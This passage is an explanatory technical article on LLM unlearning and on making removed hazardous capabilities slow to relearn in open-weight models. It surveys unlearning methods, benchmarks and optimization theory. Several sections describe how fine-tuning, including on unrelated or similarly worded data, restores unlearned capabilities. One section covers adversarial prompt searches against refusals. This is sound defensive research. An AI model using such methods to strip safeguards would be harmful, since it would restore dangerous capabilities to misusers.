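# Shaping the loss surface so that removed capabilities are slower to relearn

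## What does it mean to remove a capability from a model and to recover it?

Machine unlearning is further training or editing that aims to remove chosen knowledge, or a chosen capability, from a trained model. Researchers developed it in response to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data, and have since applied it to dangerous capabilities such as expert help with pathogens or cyberattacks. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and change, even a successful removal may not last, because a short run of further training often brings the capability back. Researchers call this relearning, and they use the term tamper resistance for how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights. Several groups have tried to make models tamper-resistant by shaping the loss surface, which is the model's loss as a function of its weights. They look for weights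 around which the shape of this surface makes relearning slow.

### Training and the loss surface

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. During training, developers score those probabilities with a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Over a dataset $D$ of $N$ examples the average loss is

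$$L_D(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the model's output on the $i$-th input and $y_i$ for the correct answer.

The gradient, $\nabla L$, records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction and then repeats the calculation from the new position:

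$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales each step. In practice, developers use refinements of this rule, called optimizers. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, rescales the update to each weight based on that weight's recent gradients. Pretraining runs this loop over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning runs the same loop on far less data, starting from the pretrained weights. Relearning is fine-tuning that restores what unlearning removed.

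A loss surface represents a model's loss on a fixed dataset as a height above the space of possible weights, which has one dimension per weight. Each dataset has its own surface, so the same weights can have a low loss on one dataset and a high loss on another. An unlearned model should have a low loss on general text and a high harmful loss, which is the ordinary training loss on data that teaches the removed capability. Relearning moves the weights downhill on the surface for the harmful loss.

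In a flat region the loss hardly changes as the weights move, while in a sharp region a small move changes it a lot. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. For a model with many weights, a matrix called the Hessian describes the curvature, and its entries are the second derivatives $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j$. Curvature is different from slope, since a steep ramp with constant slope has no curvature.

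A single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$ shows why curvature matters for training. The gradient is $hw$, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$. With curvature $h=1$, a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. With $h=100$, the same learning rate multiplies $w$ by $-99$ and training diverges, as it does for any learning rate above $2/h$, here 0.02. A learning rate of 0.01 would still reach the minimum in one step, so high curvature does not slow training by itself. It slows training when other directions have low curvature, because plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all directions, and a rate small enough for the high-curvature direction makes little progress along the others.

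Researchers have proposed both flattening the loss surface and making it more curved as defences. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, argue for flattening the surface of the loss that the developer minimizes during unlearning, so that small changes to the weights cannot undo the result. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, argue for raising curvature. They doubt that simple flattening can work, because training can take larger steps on a flat surface and remain stable.

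### The unlearning objective

To unlearn, a developer needs two collections of data: a forget set $D_f$, whose influence is to go, and a retain set $D_r$, on which performance must stay. Fan and colleagues give the standard objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_f(\theta\,|\,D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta\,|\,D_r).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, or behaves in some other way the developer has chosen. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is often the ordinary training loss on $D_r$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. At $\lambda=0$ nothing in the objective prevents training from ruining the model, and a very large $\lambda$ leaves the unwanted knowledge in place.

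Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The oldest choice is gradient ascent, which increases the prediction loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper bound, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the updates stay large even on examples the model has already forgotten, so the weights keep drifting until the model produces gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference adds ordinary descent on the retain set, minimizing $L_{D_r}-\lambda L_{D_f}$, which partly preserves the model's general abilities.

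Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the remedy that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones, here the forget set. If $r$ is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer divided by the probability that the original model gave it, the loss averages

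$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)$$

over the forget set, with $\beta$ a positive constant. The gradient of this expression is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. That factor equals 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so forgotten examples stop driving the weights. As $\beta$ goes to 0 the method turns back into gradient ascent.

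*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. On hazardous text, the forget loss pulls the activations at one chosen layer towards a large vector in a fixed random direction, so later layers have trouble processing them. On harmless text, the retain loss keeps the activations close to those of the original model. RMU updates only three layers.

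*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which specifies what the model should output in place of the removed knowledge. The original model reads each text on the target topic twice, once after a prefix that presents the writer as an expert and once after a prefix that presents the writer as a novice. ELM then trains the model to raise the probability of tokens that are more likely after the novice prefix and lower the probability of tokens that are more likely after the expert prefix. The training adjusts low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the early layers, and keeps the original weights frozen.

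### The retrained reference and the benchmarks

Whether a model has forgotten something depends on what it is compared with, and the usual ideal is a reference model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) state this requirement in terms of probability in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field. Training involves chance, so both retraining and unlearning produce a distribution over possible weights. For any region of weight space, the probability that unlearning produces weights in that region must be at most $e^\epsilon$ times the probability that retraining does, plus a small amount $\zeta$, and the same bound must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. When $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

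Training a reference model without the data to be forgotten usually takes too much compute at the scale of a large language model. TOFU, a test of fictitious unlearning, avoids this problem by using biographies of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Because the model learns these facts only during fine-tuning, repeating that step without the chosen authors gives a true reference with modest compute. Forget quality measures how close the unlearned model is to this reference on the forget set, and model utility measures its performance on other tasks. Earlier methods struggled to forget 10 per cent of the authors, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues got reasonable results with NPO-based methods at 50 per cent and above. Another benchmark, MUSE, tests the erasure of copyrighted text.

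WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, comes closest to testing for dangerous capabilities. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing hazardous knowledge, the writers asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but one that scores high is not necessarily dangerous, because it may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working sequence.

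WMDP has no reference model retrained without the hazardous knowledge, because that knowledge comes from pretraining. The nearest substitute is a model whose developers filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data. Researchers therefore read the WMDP score alongside a score for general ability, often from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. RMU lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, and its MMLU score from 58.1 to 57.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that scores fell heavily on the MMLU subjects closest to the target, virology and computer security. ELM lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model's score on the biology questions from 71.3 to 32.2 per cent, and its MMLU score from 63.7 to 61.6.

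All these figures describe a model before any further training. Zhang, Xia and colleagues argue that a test of forgetting should also measure how easily the model relearns with minimal guidance. In an experiment with image classifiers, they applied several unlearning methods to one class of pictures and then ran a recovery procedure. During recovery, every method except fine-tuning differed clearly from the baseline, a model retrained without that class. The baseline is useful here because the time it needs to learn the class indicates how long learning takes for a model that never saw it.

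### Removal and refusal

Most developers guard against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. This training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a prompt that gets around the refusal, called a jailbreak, can still elicit it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself so that jailbreaks can't elicit it.

Li and colleagues tested this on Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model, with an automated search for adversarial prompts. The original model refused both test questions, but the search overcame its refusals in fewer than 50 steps. Against the RMU version, the search had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computation. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the RMU version's activations. These did only slightly better than chance. The search covered only two questions,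 but its results and those of the probes suggest that RMU does something other than teach refusal.

Neither test changed the model's weights. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for companies that keep their weights private and sell access, and they acknowledged that changing only three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three depths of forgetting. In behavioural suppression, the model only stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces are weaker but still present. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to the retrained reference, and the survey found no method that achieves this. Even after true forgetting, a person who already has suitable training data can teach the model the subject again.

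### The threat model and the aim

A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor how people use it and fix problems. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not roll back in the same way. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that runs outside it, as the paper points out, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

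The defender therefore acts once, before release. After that, the other party, called the attacker in the literature, holds the weights and chooses the training data, the optimizer, the learning rate and when to stop. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers who have the resources to train a comparable model from scratch or to distill one (train a new model on an existing model's outputs), because no property of the released weights would hinder them much. They also distinguish two settings that require different standards of proof. In the first, nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and the developer wants to prevent accidental misuse and strengthen existing safeguards. In the second, a motivated attacker studies the defence and adapts to it.

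Success in either setting is a number of steps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it as a hitting time. Take a released model with weights $\theta$, a set of harmful training data $D_f$ and an attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$, meaning a full specification of the optimizer, the learning-rate rule, the weights that may change and the random sampling of data. The hitting time

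$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})=\inf\{\,t:\ \mathbb{E}[L_{D_f}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\,\}$$

is the first step at which the expected harmful loss falls to a threshold $\epsilon$. If it never does, the hitting time is infinite. Against a whole family of attacks the figure that counts is the smallest one, because an attacker is free to pick the fastest protocol. A defence that holds at one learning rate and fails at another has, by this measure, failed.

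Experiments often use a test score instead of the loss threshold. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, for instance, count the steps until a model passes 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. The delay is useless unless the defender releases a model that still works generally, and the attacker also needs a working model at the end. In the same experiments, a run therefore counts as a success for the defence if it doubles the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

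No known method prevents recovery altogether, which would require an infinite hitting time under every protocol available to the attacker. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only aim to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They are also unsure how useful a delay is. Thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear whether having to obtain suitable training data would delay an attacker longer.

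## Why do removed capabilities come back so quickly?

An unlearned capability often returns within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, a tiny fraction of the training that first produced it. Unlearning must therefore leave the weights close to values that would restore the capability. There are two accounts of why. On the suppression account, the weights still store the knowledge, and unlearning only keeps it from affecting the output. On the erasure account, unlearning destroys part of the knowledge, but the model keeps so much related knowledge, such as the field's vocabulary, that it can rebuild the missing part with little training.

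*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives an example of suppression in a small artificial network. The unit that signals a feature is inactive until its input passes a threshold. After suppression, the network still computed a useful score for the feature, but the score was below the threshold. Restoring the unit's bias, a single number, partly exposed the score again.

The two accounts predict different numbers of training steps to relearn a removed capability. If unlearning only blocks access to knowledge, the number should depend on how strong the block is and hardly at all on how much knowledge is blocked. Training on a few of the removed facts should bring back the others too. If unlearning erases the knowledge, the training data must supply every missing fact again. The number of steps should then grow with the amount of material, and an unlearned model should need about as many as a model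 that never learned the subject.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta),\,Y)=0,$$

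where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the weights would help someone predict the answer. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not have come out predictably different. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large language model, so researchers look for indirect evidence by training the model further.

### The first evidence

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto used relearning time to test forgetting in neural networks in 2020. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the novels, about a tenth of their text, made it almost as good as the original model at continuing Harry Potter passages. Because the sentences came from the novels themselves, the model could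 have either recovered suppressed knowledge or learned it again. A second test favours suppression, because on easy questions linear probes read the right answer from the unlearned model's activations as accurately as from the original's.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reported that fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples could recover most hazardous capabilities in models edited with RMU. Because those examples did not contain the hazardous knowledge, it must have remained in the weights. The probes that Li and colleagues trained on an RMU model did little better than chance, but this does not show that the knowledge was gone. As Deeb and Roger point out, a linear probe is trained on activations and can miss information that remains in the weights.

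Deeb and Roger tested this reasoning on facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events. They unlearned all the facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. On facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model achieved after the same retraining. As a check, they gave the same kind of training to a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. It reached only 31.2 per cent on the held-out birthdays, where guessing would give 25. Recovery stayed high even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent.

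However, Deeb and Roger found that two of the three unlearning methods held recovery below 35 per cent when a model had learned the invented birthdays by fine-tuning. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so an unlearning method may look more robust on TOFU than it would against knowledge from pretraining.

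### Comparison with a model that was never taught

Relearning a capability in few training steps is weak evidence that it was only suppressed unless there is a baseline, because a capable model may also learn a new subject quickly. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) makes this comparison for image classifiers that had unlearned one class. Several unlearning methods left the class easy to recover, but only some left it easier to recover than in a matching classifier retrained without the class.

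*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides a similar baseline for language models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of the pretraining text that scored highest for medical content, then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers from PubMed. The largest filtered model, pretrained on some 20 billion tokens, needed about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. When they also applied RMU, an unlearning method, to the filtered model, it needed 150,000. By this measure, a model that has seen little medical text can catch up quickly, so quick recovery does not have to mean that the knowledge was in the model all along.

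How quickly a capability seems to return probably depends a lot on how it is measured. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove material related to biological threats withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of such text. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs the facts to do well on a test of knowledge. Filtering also misses some medical text, so Glarou and Jaggi's baseline model already knew some medicine.

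### Retracing the erasing update

Nobody can look up where a fact is stored in a large model. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied two-layer networks small enough to interpret by reading their weights. Each network learned to recognize when a logical formula is true. The formula has several clauses and is true when at least one of them is satisfied. Each clause is satisfied when a particular group of inputs is switched on. A clause stands for a concept, and its pattern is visible in the first layer of weights.

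They removed a clause in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. The third was distillation into a new, randomly initialized network, using only data without the clause. They counted a clause as recovered when the network again recognized 80 per cent of the cases that satisfy it. They stopped each run after 60 steps.

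| Removal method | Cosine distance from the original clause pattern | Median steps, training on the removed clause | Training only on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 37 steps; 54% of runs did not recover |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 14 steps; 17% of runs did not recover |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | No run recovered |

A cosine distance of 0 means two patterns point the same way, and a distance of 1 means they are unrelated. Gradient ascent and the task vector suppressed the clause but barely changed its pattern, and training on other clauses often brought it back. The distilled network had a new pattern, and training on other clauses never restored the removed one. It also failed to relearn the clause within 60 steps when the training data mixed all the clauses, including the removed one.

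Kodama and colleagues then checked which way the weights moved during recovery. For each neuron and clause, let $d_0$ be the difference between the erased and the original weights, and $d_f$ the change that the later fine-tuning made. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated the fraction

$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}.$$

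A fraction of 1 means that recovery ran exactly along the line of the erasing update. For the removed clause, the averages were between 0.97 and 1.00 after task vector removal and between 0.85 and 1.00 after gradient ascent. Most clauses had four to eight inputs, and a random direction in that many dimensions would average about 0.3 to 0.4, so recovery was far from random drift. The figures may still overstate how closely recovery retraced the erasure, because the inputs within a clause are interchangeable and almost any update that acts on the whole clause will move their weights together. It is unknown whether large language models also recover along the line of the erasing update.

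### Fast suppression and slow erasure

The networks edited with gradient ascent stayed close to their starting point because the editing was brief. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied much longer suppressing training in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. In the main experiment, each symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only three of the six.

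The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules. Internally, however, they still represented a deleted rule as equivalent to a kept rule with the same meaning, and this equivalence took orders of magnitude more steps to disappear. The time to suppress the output was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time to lose the internal representation was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. With the optimizer Luo and colleagues used, each step moves a weight by roughly $\eta$. If all the steps point the same way, the weight travels about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel and the weight travels only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, so covering a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues conclude that a consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise slowly removes the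 internal representation.

Networks from many points in the fine-tuning were trained again on the full grammar, and relearning time was the number of steps until they used deleted rules 45 per cent of the time, close to the original 50. At every level of the grammar, relearning took more steps when the suppressing fine-tuning had lasted longer. The increase began while a probe could still read the representations almost perfectly, so lost knowledge cannot be the only cause. Longer fine-tuning also makes the deleted rules less probable, and relearning has to undo that.

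The advantage over learning from scratch also shrank over time. When relearning started after the output had changed but before the representations had, the networks relearned the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. When it started at the latest point, they relearned only the top level faster, and the lower three took longer than from scratch. These relearning curves come from a single run.

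Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 34-million-parameter model that they trained on mixed English and French text and then fine-tuned on English alone. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model relearned French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took nearly as long as a model trained only on English. The suppression account fits the early stage of forgetting, and the erasure account fits the late one. Others have found recoverable knowledge in unlearned language models, and Luo and colleagues place those models between the two stages. But their experiments used ordinary training on narrower data, and deliberate unlearning may proceed differently.

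Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a reason why suppression affects many facts at once. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Recall of one of the old sets collapsed, partly returned although none of its facts had reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. In their simplified model of memory, the network looks up each fact with a key

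$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is a component common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets the share of the common part. When the answers to the new facts resemble one another, learning them pushes the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. The shift hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them, so reversing that one shift brings many of them back. When Palit and colleagues removed the common shift in the transformer, the collapse disappeared.

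### Predicting which models recover

If a common change hides many facts, we should learn more about recovery from measuring the whole model than from measuring any one fact. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Measure, Don't Optimize* by applying a measure called J-Access to 398 publicly released models that eight unlearning methods had produced on TOFU. They estimate how a small change in a middle layer affects the later layers on average, then use this estimate to translate the middle layer's activations into a ranking of the vocabulary. J-Access is based on how often part of a forgotten author's name appears in the top ten when the model's answer does not contain it. A score of 1 matches the original model, and 0 matches the reference model retrained without those authors.

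The median score was 0.69, and 85 per cent of the models retained more access than the reference. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.70 between the models' J-Access scores before this training and the number of steps to recovery, so models with more remaining access tended to recover in fewer steps. The scores' correlation with how much knowledge came back was weaker, at 0.35, and fell to 0.18 among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting.

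The measure did not reliably predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that did not, its different versions ranked the pair correctly 50 to 56 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval pathway that many facts share, and that training on a few of those facts restores it for the rest.

They also tried to make unlearning more durable by training models to score low on J-Access. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned rose from 28 to 39 per cent. A separate measure of how deeply the knowledge had been deleted barely changed, so the training had hidden the traces that J-Access detects. In other models, where the separate measure indicated deep deletion, 2.5 per cent of facts returned after gradient difference and none after RMU. Where it indicated shallow deletion, the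 figures were 80 and 70 per cent. Song and colleagues give no utility score for the RMU models, so it is unclear whether those models were still useful. Deeb and Roger's caution about fine-tuned facts applies to all these results.

### Which training data bring a capability back

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence structure can matter more than topic, which earlier work had suggested was what let training data revive forgotten material. They made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then trained some copies on other questions about the same authors, and others on questions worded like the test but about authors the model was supposed to remember. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors restored no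 names, while training on the same wording restored them within a few updates.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to gradient ascent having raised the loss more on a phrase the answers all repeat, such as "The full name of the author is", than on the names themselves. Training on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the model began producing the names again. The gradient from these sentences also aligned much more closely with the gradient from the forgotten questions. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so the effect may be weaker for hazardous knowledge scattered across ordinary scientific prose.

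Some suppression survives unrelated training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a small model was edited to suppress a memorized secret, and the probability it gave the secret stayed below 0.3 per cent throughout 50 steps of training on other material. Training on the secret itself brought it back in one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model.

### What a geometric defence has to change

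In most of these experiments, unlearning left the weights a short distance from a point where the capability works, and gradients from several kinds of data led back towards it. A defence based on the loss surface has to make that return longer or slower. It can move the weights further away, put a loss barrier in between, or change the slope and curvature so that each training step makes less progress towards that point. The defence has to work against every dataset whose gradient leads back, including harmless-looking ones, so testing only on the forget set would miss some of the ways the capability can return.

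Such a defence does not strictly need to erase the knowledge. Erasure alone would only make the model as slow to learn as one that was never taught, and it may be possible to make relearning slower still. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained models on the filtered text while taking a step of gradient ascent on medical documents every 50 steps. The largest of these models needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to reach the unfiltered model's loss, about 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone, while its loss on general text rose only slightly.

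## What decides how many training steps recovery takes?

How much a defence delays recovery depends on the shape of the harmful loss around the released weights and on the attacker's training method. Optimization theory describes mathematically how these two factors affect how quickly training reaches a minimum. Most of its results concern surfaces far simpler than a language model's, but they still show which properties of the surface a defender could change, and which of those changes an attacker can cancel by choosing another learning rate or optimizer.

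### The standard bounds

The theory needs a limit on how sharply the surface bends. Let $h_{\max}$ be the largest curvature in any direction at any point, so that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $h_{\max}d$. Gradient descent with learning rate $1/h_{\max}$ then lowers the loss at every step by at least

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert^2}{2h_{\max}}.$$

These reductions cannot add up to more than the gap between the starting loss and the minimum, so the gradient cannot stay large for ever. From this, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues derive that

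$$k=\left(\frac{h_{\max}D}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

steps are enough to find a point where the gradient is no larger than $\epsilon$, with $D$ the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. The surface does not have to be bowl-shaped for this result to hold. But a small gradient is a weak guarantee, because the gradient is also small on a plateau where the loss is still high.

Stronger guarantees exist for convex surfaces, which are shaped like a bowl, so that any minimum is the lowest point. Nesterov's method, from 1983, adds momentum to gradient descent. Each step keeps part of the previous step's movement, and the method measures the gradient at the point where that movement leads. On a convex surface it brings the loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after

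$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2h_{\max}D^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

steps. Multiplying the largest curvature by 100 multiplies the first bound by 10,000 but the second only by about 10.

If the curvature is also at least $h_{\min}>0$ in every direction, the surface is strongly convex and has a condition number $\kappa=h_{\max}/h_{\min}$. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, build a defence on the standard bound for gradient descent in this case:

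$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_*\rVert^2\le\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^t\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the minimum. The closer $\kappa$ is to 1, the faster the right-hand side shrinks.

An attacker can do better than gradient descent. Bubeck, Lee and Singh (2015), in *A geometric alternative to Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent*, give a method that replaces $1/\kappa$ in this bound with $1/\sqrt\kappa$. This matches the optimal rate for first-order methods, which use only losses and gradients. At a condition number of 100, the guaranteed cut in squared distance rises from 1 per cent per step to 10 per cent. A defender who makes the condition number ten times larger therefore multiplies the bound on the number of steps by about ten for gradient descent, but only by about three for the faster methods.

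### A steep direction and a flat one

The smallest surface with a condition number has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\big(\kappa x^2+y^2\big).$$

Its curvature is $\kappa$ along $x$ and 1 along $y$. With learning rate $1/\kappa$, gradient descent takes $x$ to its minimum in one step, while each step multiplies $y$ by $1-1/\kappa$. The number of steps that cuts the error in $y$ by 99 per cent is

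$$t=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-1/\kappa)},$$

rounded up.

| Condition number | Steps at learning rate $1/h_{\max}$ | Steps at learning rate $2/(h_{\max}+h_{\min})$ | Steps that the general bound guarantees are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 23 | 88 |
| 100 | 459 | 231 | 917 |

The larger learning rate in the third column overshoots along $x$ and undershoots along $y$, so both errors shrink at the same speed. *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that, for strongly convex surfaces in general, the larger rate reduces the number of steps by a constant factor. With either rate, raising the condition number from 10 to 100 makes gradient descent about ten times slower.

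All of the delay comes from the flat direction. If recovery required a change only in $x$, it would take one step at any condition number. The condition number therefore slows an attacker only when relearning the capability requires moving along directions much flatter than the steepest one. Large networks have many nearly flat directions even without a defense, and they still fine-tune quickly, so a high condition number for the whole model is poor evidence of a delay.

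### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

The last column of the table is about twice the true number of steps at learning rate $1/h_{\max}$, even on this simple surface. Bounds of this kind limit the error from above, so they show that a certain number of steps is enough, but far fewer might also be enough. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues write their two results with the sign "$k\ge$" and describe them as the number of steps needed. However, they derive them by finding the step at which an upper bound on the error reaches $\epsilon$, and the actual error may reach $\epsilon$ much earlier.

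In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) object to defences that rely on the condition number. They call a high condition number necessary for slow convergence but not sufficient, because training can be fast even when the upper limit on the error falls slowly. It is necessary only if the attacker uses a sensible learning rate, since a tiny one makes training slow on any surface.

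Optimization theory also has lower bounds, which do establish that fewer steps fail. However, as *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) explains, they concern whether a class of problems contains some difficult problem that no algorithm of a given kind can solve faster. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) gives one for strongly convex surfaces. On the hardest surface with condition number $\kappa$, no first-order method can in the long run multiply the remaining loss gap by less than

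$$\rho=\left(\frac{1-1/\sqrt\kappa}{1+1/\sqrt\kappa}\right)^2$$

per step. At a condition number of 100 this is about 0.67. Cutting the distance by 99 per cent in the quadratic example cuts the loss gap by 99.99 per cent, which would take about 23 steps at that rate, compared with 459 for plain gradient descent. A defender who wanted 10,000 steps from this bound would need a condition number of roughly 19 million, and would also need the model's surface to be as hard as the worst one in the class.

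*On Lower and Upper Bounds in Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2014) notes that a first-order method can find the exact minimum of a quadratic with $d$ weights after $d+1$ iterations, so three are enough for the quadratic with two weights, whatever its condition number. With billions of weights, the limit of $d+1$ is too large to help an attacker in practice, but the example shows that the condition number alone does not determine how many steps are needed.

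A defender needs a minimum number of steps for one particular surface. Nguyen and colleagues come closer to this by bringing in the size of the gradient. A simple version of their argument uses the fact that a convex surface never falls below its tangent. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can therefore lower the loss by at most $\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. If the gradient never exceeds $G$ along the way, lowering the loss by $\Delta$ takes at least

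$$\frac{\Delta}{\eta\,G^2}$$

steps. Fewer steps really do fail here, but only for plain gradient descent at the chosen learning rate, and only if the gradient stays small along the whole route. A defender shapes the surface near the released weights and may have little control over it further away. Nguyen and colleagues' full bounds combine gradient size with the condition number. They assume a strongly convex loss and a gradient computed on the whole dataset at every step, whereas language models have non-convex losses and train on small random batches.

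### Plateaus and the choice of optimizer

Suppose the attacker uses a learning rate of 0.01 and has to cross a plateau one unit wide with constant slope $g$. Plain gradient descent moves $0.01g$ per step, so it needs 100 steps if $g = 1$ and 100,000 if $g = 0.001$, which matches the minimum from the formula above.

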